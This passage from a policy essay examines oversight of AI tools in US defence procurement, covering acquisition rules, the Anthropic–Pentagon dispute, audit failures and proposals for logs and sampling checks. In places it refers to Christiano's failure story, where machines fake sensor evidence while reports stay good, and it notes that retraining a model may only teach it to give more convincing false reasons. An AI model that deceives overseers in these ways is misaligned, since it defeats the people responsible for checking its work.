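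*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people still read the directive as covering munitions, although more of the decision to strike now happens in software that merges sensor data and assigns targets. CSIS would count any agent that can select and engage targets unaided as an autonomous weapon, even if it exists only as software. This fits the directive's own definition, which depends on what the human operator does rather than what the weapon is made of. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also argues for updating the definitions instead of starting again. But even the CSIS version would cover only targeting, so it would exclude software that recommends which drone to buy.

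### Who has to choose the winner?

The Federal Acquisition Regulation is the main rulebook for federal purchasing. It has long allowed a selection authority to use reports that other people prepared, but the final decision must represent that official's "independent judgment", and the official must document the reasons for it, including any tradeoffs. (The government began rewriting the regulation in 2025, so the wording may differ between agencies and from year to year.)

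An official can meet this standard while relying heavily on others. A selection authority who reads the evaluation board's report, thinks about it and agrees with every word has still made a judgement. That was already true when people wrote all the reports, and the rule does not distinguish between a report by five engineers and one by a language model. No acquisition rule appears to specifically cover AI in bid evaluation, which is partly why a dispute like TRAX's depends on general standards of reasonableness.

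Another body of law reserves some work for government employees. Congress has defined an "inherently governmental function" as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Acquisition rules have traditionally put several purchasing decisions in this category, including what to buy, which requirements documents to approve and who wins the contract. Officials wrote these rules to stop contractors from running the government's purchasing, so a company's consultant can't vote on an evaluation board.

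It is less clear what happens if the board uses the company's software instead of its consultant. An agency would presumably answer that its employee clicked "approve". The Defense Logistics Agency made a similar argument about PACE, its automated buying system, saying the software was the contracting officer's "electronic agent", but the inspector general didn't accept this.

An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets more specific rules for AI. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and give those affected a way to appeal. Some of this would help a losing bidder, but the Pentagon largely falls outside the rules. Even a civilian agency might argue that the rules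 on human oversight don't apply to a tool that drafts the strengths and weaknesses of bids, because a person makes the decision and the tool's output is therefore never a "principal basis" for an award.

Trump's June 2026 memo called for a separate policy on AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. The policy should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", which gives its drafters a lot of discretion. Federal law excludes many routine business systems, such as payroll and logistics, from its definition of a national security system. Unless the drafters add a sentence to cover such systems, neither policy might apply to a Pentagon tool that reads bids for a catering contract, since the tool is a routine business system but belongs to the military.

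The same memo cancelled President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance based on it. That guidance had required agencies to train operators of high-impact systems and to reduce the risk that people would rely too much on those systems.

### Buying "truth-seeking" AI

On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who runs the Pentagon's contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders instructions for applying Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" to the language models the Pentagon buys. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is mandatory, though each office can adapt the templates to the risks of a particular purchase.

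Under Trump's order, models must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Pentagon must get enough information from the seller to determine whether a model complies. An attachment to Tenaglia's memo notes that a reseller may know less about a model than its developer does.

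These rules could help with the drone-buying adviser, which repeated a claim about jamming that nobody had tested. A model that flagged uncertainty would have included this warning, which would have been more useful to the official than most of the other five pages.

However, the adviser could pass a check for partisanship and still favour familiar companies. Officials would probably judge compliance mostly from the seller's own documents, which describe the model in general rather than how it handled two particular proposals. Tenaglia's templates cover how to buy a model but not how an evaluation board should use one.

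### Does anyone have to understand the design?

Before 2025, the Pentagon's JCIDS procedure required staff to write down the military problem behind each major requirement. This produced a lot of paperwork and didn't stop people from copying old figures, but it gave reviewers something to question. Each service now decides its own requirements. The general who approves one must have the authority to do so, but no obvious rule requires the general to find out the reason for it, such as why a drone must fly for forty minutes.

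Congress gives plans for the size and makeup of the military some scrutiny through the budget. The Pentagon sends it documents justifying what it wants to buy, and members can ask why the Army needs 2,000 drones and not 500. But if planners took the number from a program that had run thousands of simulated wars, the actual reason might be that 2,000 scored best. A language model could then write a plausible strategic justification that had played no part in choosing the number.

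The rules for engineering are better. The Pentagon's system-safety standard, Military Standard 882E, requires engineers to list a system's hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and reduce the risks. An official must then sign off on whatever risk remains. Engineers who applied this process to the thirteen-propeller drone would have to know what happened when a propeller failed or a battery caught fire, but not why the drone had thirteen propellers. That is often enough for safety, but it leaves open whether the drone was sensible to build.

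The Pentagon has also started to write rules for software developed with AI's help. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which sets procedures for this work, took effect on 8 September 2026. The guidance is about code, so it is unlikely to help an engineer who is given a machine-designed wing.

The strongest candidate for a general rule is the Pentagon's "traceable" principle, which, unlike the directive, isn't limited to weapons. It is one of the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. Under it, relevant staff should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" behind the Pentagon's AI, and should be able to audit its data sources and design procedures.

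Read generously, this principle would stop an evaluation board from using a tool that nobody there understood. But it calls for an understanding of the AI, not of its recommendations. A board member could take a good course on language models and still not know why this one marked down the radio. A contractor's private design program may not count as the Pentagon's AI, and "appropriate" is as flexible here as in the directive.

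American rules seem to have a gap, because none clearly mandates that a military requirement, a force plan or a machine-made design be understandable to the person who approves it. The gap appeared when software began to do work that people had done. Before then, the rules probably didn't need such a provision, because a sceptical general could ask the person who had done the work to explain it.

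It would be unreasonable to require every approving officer to understand everything. Few generals could explain the metallurgy of a turbine blade, and jet engines are not considered illegitimate for that reason. But some engineer can explain a conventional engine, and the general can usually find that engineer.

Trump's June memo also requires the military's AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary. People in Christiano's story have this kind of control for a long time. The memo's definitions of reliability and robustness are also about performance, and none of the three definitions includes understanding why a system does what it does.

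### Less time and fewer testers

A duty to exercise judgement does little good if overseers have no time to exercise it. The November 2025 acquisition reform put each group of related programmes under a single executive and required these executives to prioritise speed. Congress agreed with much of this. MeriTalk's *Congress Reaches Deal on FY26 Defense Bill* reported that the leaders of its armed services committees promoted the 2026 defence act as "cutting red tape, accelerating decision-making".

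Faster approval doesn't always weaken oversight. When nine officials must sign a form, the fourth has little reason to read it closely. A single official who knows that nobody else will check it may read it very carefully, but still needs enough time and people who can answer questions.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for the newest commercial models to reach the Pentagon's users within 30 days of their public release. It also set up a board that could waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfectly aligned AI. If an office took six weeks to test each new model on 50 past competitions before using it on a live one, the Pentagon's users would have the model twelve days before the office had its results.

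In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance, and then a corrected copy, to shorten approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. He is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's planners must confer with Congress about its purchasing powers by the end of December. According to their memo, if no legislation is forthcoming, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." The Pentagon could therefore consult Congress and go ahead with much of the plan anyway.

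The Pentagon's central office for operational testing has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46, on the grounds that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The argument about duplication has some merit, since the services' own testers do most of the flying and shooting, but they lack the central office's independence.

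In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee nonetheless approved a draft of the 2027 defence act that would give the testing office the added job of checking that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and have the department keep a central record of failures and near misses. Liang describes the House version as sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon.

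The Senate draft would require autonomous weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. This would be a good model for purchasing too, because a drone's choice of targets could otherwise be better documented than the evaluation board's decision to buy it. Special Operations Command told bidders that its proposal-reading tool saved no report data.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published a text negotiated with the House on 8 December. The Senate's requirements will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that becomes law.

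### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's suppliers, tried to hold it to stricter limits than the Pentagon's own rules contain. Anthropic didn't want the military to use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

According to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report by Toh and Ayoub (2026), American forces had reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and a standoff between Anthropic and the Pentagon followed. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its limits. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

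Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons without a person involved. The Pentagon argued that a company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. They disagreed partly because Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons after review, while Anthropic's terms did not allow them.

In his June memo, Trump sided with the Pentagon. Agencies must ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this requirement as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how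 the government uses their products. The memo's wording is slightly narrower because it applies to repeated conduct, but a company negotiating a contract would be wise to assume the firm is right.

The Pentagon has a good case on part of this, because a company that could switch off a model during a battle would have a power that nobody elected it to hold. CSIS wants the military to own its targeting software for much the same reason. The ban on unannounced changes would also help evaluation boards if it covered their tools, because a board needs to know that the same model is used for every proposal.

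So much of this work is secret that a supplier may be one of the few outsiders who know what the military is doing with a model. If suppliers can't refuse military uses of their models, they no longer act as a check, and most of the remaining checks belong to the government.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had little to do with whether people can understand a model's answers. A procurement official who used Claude to compare drones would have understood the reasons for its answer no better under Anthropic's terms than under the Pentagon's.

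### What governments have put in writing

International talks have also concentrated on the moment of attack. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks run by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. By March 2026, governments had still not agreed on a definition of these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban, which the United States does not support. In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to start negotiating from a draft text.

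Close allies word the human's role differently. The Cove, a website for Australian Army personnel, lists three formulations among Australia's coalition partners. The American one calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", while Britain's policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". Neither phrase covers the person who writes a procurement requirement.

The US State Department issued a political declaration on military AI in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. It covers software that supports decisions as well as weapons. The endorsing states agree that defence staff should be able to audit how developers built a military AI system and what data they used. The declaration is the best starting point for an overseer who wants an international basis for questioning a procurement tool, but no court or inspector could enforce it because it isn't binding.

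The European Union's AI Act sets detailed, binding duties of human oversight, but it exempts AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states insisted that national security was their own responsibility. Many tools for reading bids would also suit a city council buying buses, and a company that sold the same tool to a defence ministry and a council would still have to meet whatever duties the act places on the civilian version. A separate 2009 directive lets losing bidders for many European defence contracts ask why they lost and seek a review, whatever software the ministry used.

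The American and Chinese governments have agreed on less than their statements suggest. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That sentence isn't specific to the military, and neither government defined "control" or "involved".

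In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower and clearer commitment, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The Senate's draft defence act would go further for the United States by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Read literally, Bessent's version would cover purchasing, since choosing a missile supplier is a military decision. But a selection authority who signed an award written by a machine would count as "involved".

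### Is existing law enough?

The Pentagon says the law already makes people responsible. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. The advantages are that an officer can't blame the algorithm and Congress doesn't need to pass a new law each time the technology changes. The United States has also argued at the UN that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and so reduce civilian casualties, a benefit that a ban would prevent.

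Critics doubt that these responsibilities mean much in practice. Toh and Ayoub argue that Congress and the public often can't learn which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting, or whether they work. They also question whether the Pentagon has the data to monitor privately owned systems. They considered the rules inadequate even under Biden. They focus on weapons and surveillance, but private ownership is just as much of a problem for a drone maker's design software. The Electronic Privacy Information Center goes further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissing the June memo's references to constitutional rights as "lip service".

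The Dutch peace organisation PAX campaigns for a binding treaty that would guarantee meaningful human control over the use of force. Such a treaty would help most with the weapons that worry PAX, but would do little about procurement. Privacy International, a British charity, has pressed governments that buy surveillance technology to be open about their deals with companies and to submit them to independent oversight. Those demands could be applied fairly easily to an AI tool that evaluates bids, though a defence ministry would have stronger grounds for keeping some details secret.

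The Pentagon's view is at least coherent for the use of force. A commander who doesn't understand what an autonomous weapon will do can decline to use it, and the directive requires the training and tests a commander would need to make that decision. The view is weaker for purchasing and design. Existing law makes it possible to identify the general who approved the forty-minute requirement, or the selection authority who signed the award, and hold them responsible, but it doesn't ensure that they could have known what was wrong.

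## Is the fear overstated?

Weak rules for purchasing software would matter little if armed forces never gave the software much of the work. There are good reasons to expect them to hand over the work slowly, and some reasons to think the handover would do less harm than Christiano feared.

### Twelve years to change a fitness test

Armies usually change slowly. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) sorts the obstacles to adopting AI into eight kinds: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, fitting new equipment into units, and human oversight. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, notes that the Army took from 2013 to 2025 to develop and settle on a new fitness test.

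Drones have fared little better. The Biden administration's Replicator programme was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. From 2014 the Army tried to pair its Apache attack helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow, which took too long to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the Apaches could. Some units left it behind when they went to war. The Army kept the programme until 2025, and published papers praising the pairing months after announcing its end.

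The Shadow is mixed evidence that the fear is overstated. A force that resists new methods will be slow to hand its purchasing to machines. But Steckler also argues that the military sticks with a change once it has committed to it, wise or not, partly because it promotes people who report success. Such a force might take ten years to adopt an opaque purchasing system, then keep using it for another ten before admitting that the system should be dropped.

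Adoption was much faster in parts of the 2026 war against Iran. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days with help from the Maven system. An official told reporters that image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day, so by then something other than the software was probably limiting the number of strikes. A cheap attack drone called LUCAS flew in combat less than a year after its maker, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract.

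Maven and LUCAS both followed years of preparation. Work on Maven began in 2017, and the programme that paid for LUCAS dates from 2022. LUCAS is also a copy of an Iranian drone, so buying it quickly didn't require anyone to accept a design that people couldn't explain.

Steckler's main case study is drones, which Steckler counts among the hardest challenges in military AI. Batteries, Chinese parts and crowded airspace limit drones but not software that reads bids. Steckler expects software to meet institutional resistance too, but thinks it is simpler to build and spread. The barriers are therefore lowest in the offices where Christiano's story begins.

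Steckler thinks a total war against an equal opponent would reduce most of the barriers to adoption, political ones among the first, though some industrial and technical problems would remain. Slow adoption would therefore protect officials much less in a war than in peacetime, when they have time to check a machine's advice anyway.

### Too weak to run a purchase?

Much military AI is still limited. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models small enough to run on a drone perform roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions, and that Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperform the machines. But a system for designing or buying drones can run in a data centre, where weight and battery life don't matter.

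AI agents have improved very quickly at office work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests them on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index was introduced, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest public model had reached 41.3 percent.

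OpenAI published figures for its own research the same month, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

These success rates are still too low for an agent to run a whole purchase alone. Suppose buying the Army's 2,000 drones took five such tasks, from drafting the requirement to comparing the bids. If the chances of success were independent and nobody corrected its mistakes, an agent that succeeded at each task 46 percent of the time would complete all five about 2 percent of the time. At 79 percent per task, it would complete all five about 31 percent of the time. Real purchases involve far more than five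 tasks, and some take years.

The figures also leave out most of what matters in defence purchasing. Officials can't check whether a force plan would win a war the way a freelance client can check finished work. Defence purchasing also involves rival companies trying to impress the agent and enemies trying to fool it, which freelance projects usually don't. OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the agents' record might be worse on a random sample. The success rates don't measure how many of the failures a busy reader would have caught.

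However, an organisation can delegate even to a weak system. The Defense Logistics Agency let PACE, its automated buying system, award hundreds of thousands of contracts using a pricing rule that auditors considered crude. Officials could similarly lose track of what they are buying through many small delegations to software that is merely convenient. The later parts of Christiano's story, in which machines fake the evidence from a whole network of sensors, need far more capable systems.

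Fully automated procurement is unlikely in 2027 because current systems are weak. But that weakness is a poor basis for long-term policy, because the leading score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in about thirteen months, and the Pentagon often keeps weapons for decades.

### Nine failed audits

Another reason for doubt is that defence planning was never intelligible, so machines can't make it much less clear. The Pentagon's accounts support this. In November 2026 the department failed its financial audit for the ninth year in a row (The Straits Times, *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances*, 2026). Khan told Congress on behalf of GAO, in *DOD Financial Management* (2026), that it is the only one of the 24 agencies covered by a 1990 law on financial management that has never passed.

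In *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (DoW OIG, 2026), the Pentagon's inspector general explained the previous year's audit failure. More than 1,600 auditors could not get enough reliable evidence to judge the accounts. This doesn't mean anybody stole the money. The auditors found 26 serious weaknesses, including missing documents and 297 major financial systems, many of them redundant. The department had also left some F-35 fighter assets out of its official property records.

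The F-35 is the most expensive weapon in the Pentagon's history, with a lifetime cost of over $1.7 trillion. GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023) found that one contractor had lost more than a million government-owned spare parts since 2018, worth over $85 million. The lost parts averaged about $85 each, but they included 34 actuator doors costing about $94,000 each. The office that runs the programme had reviewed less than 2 percent of the losses.

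The rest of the programme has also gone badly, and people made nearly all the decisions behind its problems. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that a major upgrade is over $6 billion above its original estimate and at least five years late. GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026) found that the jets could fly at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal 2021 and 44 percent in 2025.

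Financial auditors check what the department owns and has spent, not whether each purchase made sense. An army could pass its audit with a perfect record of 2,000 drones and still not know why the requirement was set at forty minutes. But a department that can't reliably trace its spare parts is unlikely to have a clear record of its reasons, which are harder to write down.

But such poor bookkeeping is a bad reason to relax about automation, because a department that doesn't know how many parts it has will struggle to notice when software orders the wrong ones.

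### Questioning people and rerunning machines

Human confusion may still be easier to investigate. GAO interviewed officials and contractors about the F-35 parts missing from the records, and found a cause that somebody could act on. Various offices and companies had never agreed whether the parts counted as "government-furnished property", so the parts didn't go into the system that tracks losses.

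The problem has proved difficult to fix, even though investigators could question everyone involved. In March 2023 the government asked the contractor to accept a list of the parts as an addition to its contract, and the contractor refused within two weeks. The Pentagon agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still lists them as open. In July 2025, over two years after the report, GAO's contact at the Pentagon was still trying to get an update.

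People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasons, and a model is easier to test in one respect. An engineer can swap the company names in two proposals and rerun a purchasing model as often as necessary to see whether its choice changes. The same test wouldn't work on an evaluation board because its members would remember the first reading.

But an investigator can ask an official about something that never reached the file, such as a phone call from a senator's office. Officials can also come forward without being asked, and they can lose their jobs or go to prison for lying. A developer can retrain a model that gives false reasons, but this may only teach it to give more convincing false reasons. Boards staffed by people also make different mistakes, so one board may notice another's mistake, but this is less likely if they all rely on the same model.

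The difference in kind between a large model and a large bureaucracy seems to lie more in responsibility than in understanding, since neither's decisions can be fully explained. When a bureaucracy fails, there are usually people who knew something and can answer for it, but the person who answers for a model's failure may have known nothing that would have helped.

### Too many trucks

AI might even make purchasing clearer, because software can read more records than any team of auditors. The Pentagon uses AI tools from Palantir and xAI to match financial records and produce documentation for its audits, The Straits Times reported. Fourteen of its 25 separately audited units passed in 2026, up from 11. It's hard to say how much the AI contributed, because officials also drew samples from a central data platform, which avoided some of the oldest systems. The Department of War announced that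 an independent examination had found the platform's financial controls sound.

Simply putting records in one place can expose errors. Reuters' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* (2026) reports that when the Army switched on a system showing all its spending together in June 2026, officials discovered that they had fewer trucks than they thought. Staff typing serial numbers had sometimes entered the letter O instead of a zero, and the maintenance system had recorded each mistake as a new vehicle. Other staff had added extra zeros to property records, which can distort how much repair money a base receives. The Army hopes to use machine learning to catch such errors earlier, but had not done so by July.

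Khan reports that linking the Pentagon's data in an analytics system called Advana helped the department avoid at least $5.5 billion in improper payments between 2020 and June 2023. Khan doesn't attribute these savings to machine learning.

All these examples concern accounting, and a tool that finds a duplicate truck doesn't necessarily show why the Army chose that truck. The purchasing tools that search test results or past contracts come closer to showing why, because an official can look up what they found. Software can also log its steps far more easily than a person can, but someone has to keep those logs.

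The new audit effort also carries a risk familiar to Christiano's readers, because a clean audit is a proxy for good financial management. Congress wants a clean audit by the end of 2028. To get there, the Pentagon plans to gather evidence for its largest balances. Khan warns that it will not prioritise repairing the faulty controls behind them for at least two years, and that there will be pressure to "cut corners" to reach the goal. If AI gets very good at assembling the documents auditors want, the department could pass while its everyday records remain poor.

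The Marine Corps has already passed its audit three times in a row, largely through manual work. Its auditors made more than 70 site visits and tested about 26 million assets, with extensive physical counts of equipment and ammunition. Auditing this way is expensive, but physical counts can expose faked records.

### Would rivalry stop anyone from slowing down?

Even officials who accept the danger may feel they have no choice. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a country that stopped alone would fall hopelessly behind its rival. Whether rivalry really has this effect depends on how much opaque weapons harm the country that buys them.

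Suppose two rival states each decide whether to go slow, by buying only weapons their engineers can explain, or to rush, by buying whatever performs best in tests. If both go slow, each scores 0. If only one rushes, it gains 2 points of military advantage and its rival loses 4. This assumes that falling behind hurts a state more than pulling ahead helps it. If both rush, neither gains an advantage. Any state that rushes also loses points for the failures and accidents of weapons it doesn't understand.

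| Harm to a state from its own opaque weapons | Its score if the rival goes slow | Its score if the rival rushes | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slow 0, rush 1 | Slow −4, rush −1 | Rush, whatever the rival does |
| 3 | Slow 0, rush −1 | Slow −4, rush −3 | Do the same as the rival |
| 5 | Slow 0, rush −3 | Slow −4, rush −5 | Go slow, whatever the rival does |

When the harm is 1, both states rush and end up with −1 each, although both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people usually have it in mind when they say that stopping is too risky. But it arises only if the harm is smaller than the advantage of rushing alone. When the harm is 3, each state rushes only if it expects the other to.

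In that middle case, how much the states must trust each other depends on how much they fear falling behind. With the numbers above, going slow is better if the chance of the rival rushing is below 50 percent. If falling behind meant losing 100 points instead of 4, that chance would have to be below about 1 percent. Christiano's phrase "military irrelevance" implies a very large loss, so two states that both wanted to go slow might still need almost perfect knowledge of each other's factories. General statements about human control, like those after the November 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, wouldn't give them that knowledge.

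Some historical evidence suggests that weapons can hurt the militaries that buy them before understanding them. Steckler writes that the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War and lost more of them to engine problems than to the enemy. The marines' M-16 rifles often failed in Vietnam. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew a year after the contract, but a series of accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and the Navy later gave up the aircraft.

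Soldiers may also refuse to use what they don't trust. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. A navy that buys such software to keep up with a rival gains no advantage from it if its captains don't install it.

These cases involve haste and poor testing, and people designed both the aircraft and the rifle. A machine-designed weapon could be thoroughly tested even if people couldn't understand its design, and the harm might then be small. The B-29 also weakens the case for concern, because the United States accepted the losses and kept flying it.

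The harm varies with the weapon. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler. That speed makes sense for a cheap drone, and a state that insisted on explaining every part would fall behind. But a missile-defence system that fails the first time it faces a real attack can't be replaced with another model the next day.

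States also act on the harm they expect, and their expectations may be wrong. In Christiano's story the reports stay good until the end, so every government would estimate the harm at close to zero. Some of the pressure in the story also comes from criminals rather than rival states. Once criminals can send drones that nobody can trace, every city needs automated defences, and a treaty between the US and China wouldn't change that.

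The two-state model also leaves out the options between stopping and rushing. A defence ministry could buy machine-designed drones and keep its own cold chamber for testing them, or let software rank bids after its evaluators have read the proposals. These precautions would require some money and a few weeks. They would make a state irrelevant only if a few weeks decided who won, and a military that needed twelve years for a fitness test could probably save that time elsewhere.

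## What would keep automated purchasing open to inspection?

An article in Washington Technology (2026) suggests a quick test of whether an organisation's automated decisions are open to inspection. The test is to pick one decision from six months ago and ask, without warning, for a record of what happened, an explanation of why, and a way for the people affected to contest it. A purchase that passes is traceable and contestable, and it is also explainable if the explanation gives the real reasons. According to the article, most organisations fail the test.

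No federal acquisition rule requires agencies to pass such a test when they use AI to evaluate bids. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported in October that companies and lawyers were pressing the council that writes the purchasing rules to set standards. Many proposals exist, and several would cost very little, but hardly anyone has published results from trying them in defence purchasing.

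### Recording who found what

In a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Roe and Turnipseed say AI tools should link each strength or weakness they suggest to the page of the proposal it is based on. An evaluator would then accept, change or reject the suggestion, and the software would log that choice. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* recommends similar records, because an agency that can't reconstruct an evaluation may struggle to defend it in a bid protest.

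With such a log, the Army could have found out in minutes whether a tool drafted the false weakness in TRAX's evaluation. If the log recorded times, the Army could also see how carefully people worked. An evaluator who accepted 180 findings in twenty minutes spent an average of under seven seconds on each and probably never opened the proposals. But the Army couldn't learn from the log why the tool chose those findings.

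Software can keep these records cheaply, so the harder problem is deciding who controls them. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide contracts, drafted a clause for AI suppliers. It would require suppliers to give the government a means of human oversight, intervention and traceability, a requirement that the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239 7001* (2026) praised as "strong and necessary". Washington Technology's *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026) reports that a technology trade group wanted GSA to exclude logs and metadata from its definition of government data. If the supplier owns the log, an auditor may need the supplier's permission to read it.

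Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA has since issued a version that agencies can use immediately, ahead of formal rulemaking. However, a contract clause binds the company that sells the tool, so it can't make an evaluator write down why they agreed with the tool.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation where several of the symposium paper's authors work, has built tools that tag evidence this way in a research setting. The paper describes how the tools work but gives no error rates.

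### Telling bidders, and questioning them

A defence agency can tell bidders that a board will use AI in a few sentences of the solicitation, and a handful have done so. A losing company learns little from a notice that the agency "may" use AI. It would learn more from a debriefing that listed the findings a tool had drafted, because it could start by comparing those with its own proposal.

An agency cannot disclose AI use it doesn't know about. Timm points out that evaluators who use unofficial tools leave no records for a bidder to rely on, and National Law Review predicts disputes over whether agencies should have preserved the prompts and outputs. Giving evaluators an approved tool that saves both would probably reduce the problem more than a ban would, because tired evaluators with several long proposals to read have an obvious reason to use a chatbot.

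Roe and Turnipseed want bidders, too, to disclose where they made material use of AI, name the tool and version, and attest that people verified every factual claim. Such a statement seems easy to sign but hard to check. A more practical idea, from a Department of Commerce guide (2026), is to use oral presentations and technical demonstrations as a guard against written bids of unknown origin. The Army could spend an afternoon asking a drone maker's engineers in person what happens to their machine-designed wing when ice forms on it, and it would be important to learn that none of them knew.

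### Checking a sample

Suppose 20 evaluation boards each use the same tool on three proposals, and it produces 60 findings per proposal. Checking all 3,600 findings at five minutes each would take 300 hours. Suppose also that 2 percent of the findings are unsupported, meaning that they don't match what is written in the proposal.

A checker could instead pick 50 findings at random. Each has a 98 percent chance of being sound, so the chance that all 50 are sound is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. The checker therefore has about a 64 percent chance of catching at least one unsupported finding. Checking 150 findings raises that chance to about 95 percent and takes twelve and a half hours.

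Checking a sample takes little effort and can show that a tool has a problem, but it doesn't fix the files. A sample of 150 would turn up about three of the 72 unsupported findings and miss the rest. The Army would then have to decide whether to check everything or stop using the tool.

The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every unsupported finding in the sample.

| Share of unsupported findings the checker would recognise | Chance of catching at least one in 50 | Chance of catching at least one in 150 |
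|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 95% |
| Half | 39% | 78% |
| One in ten | 10% | 26% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Anyone can confirm that a proposal never mentions "mirroring". But if a tool rates a strange new wing as resistant to vibration at high speed, a checker who can't follow the analysis can't tell whether the rating is right. Checking more findings of that kind doesn't help, because a sample with no detected errors could come from a good tool or a bad one.

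Roe and Turnipseed illustrate sampling with a story about the Department of Veterans Affairs, which their paper calls "hypothetical". In the story, staff check about 20 percent of the data that an AI tool extracted from more than 75 company submissions, and after one round of adjustments over 95 percent of it matches the originals. Market research takes two or three weeks instead of 8 to 12. The story is detailed and written in the past tense, but it doesn't describe real events, so it isn't evidence that sampling works.

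### Having a second team repeat the work

A separate team could read the proposals and write its own findings without seeing the tool's list, to catch strengths missing from that list.

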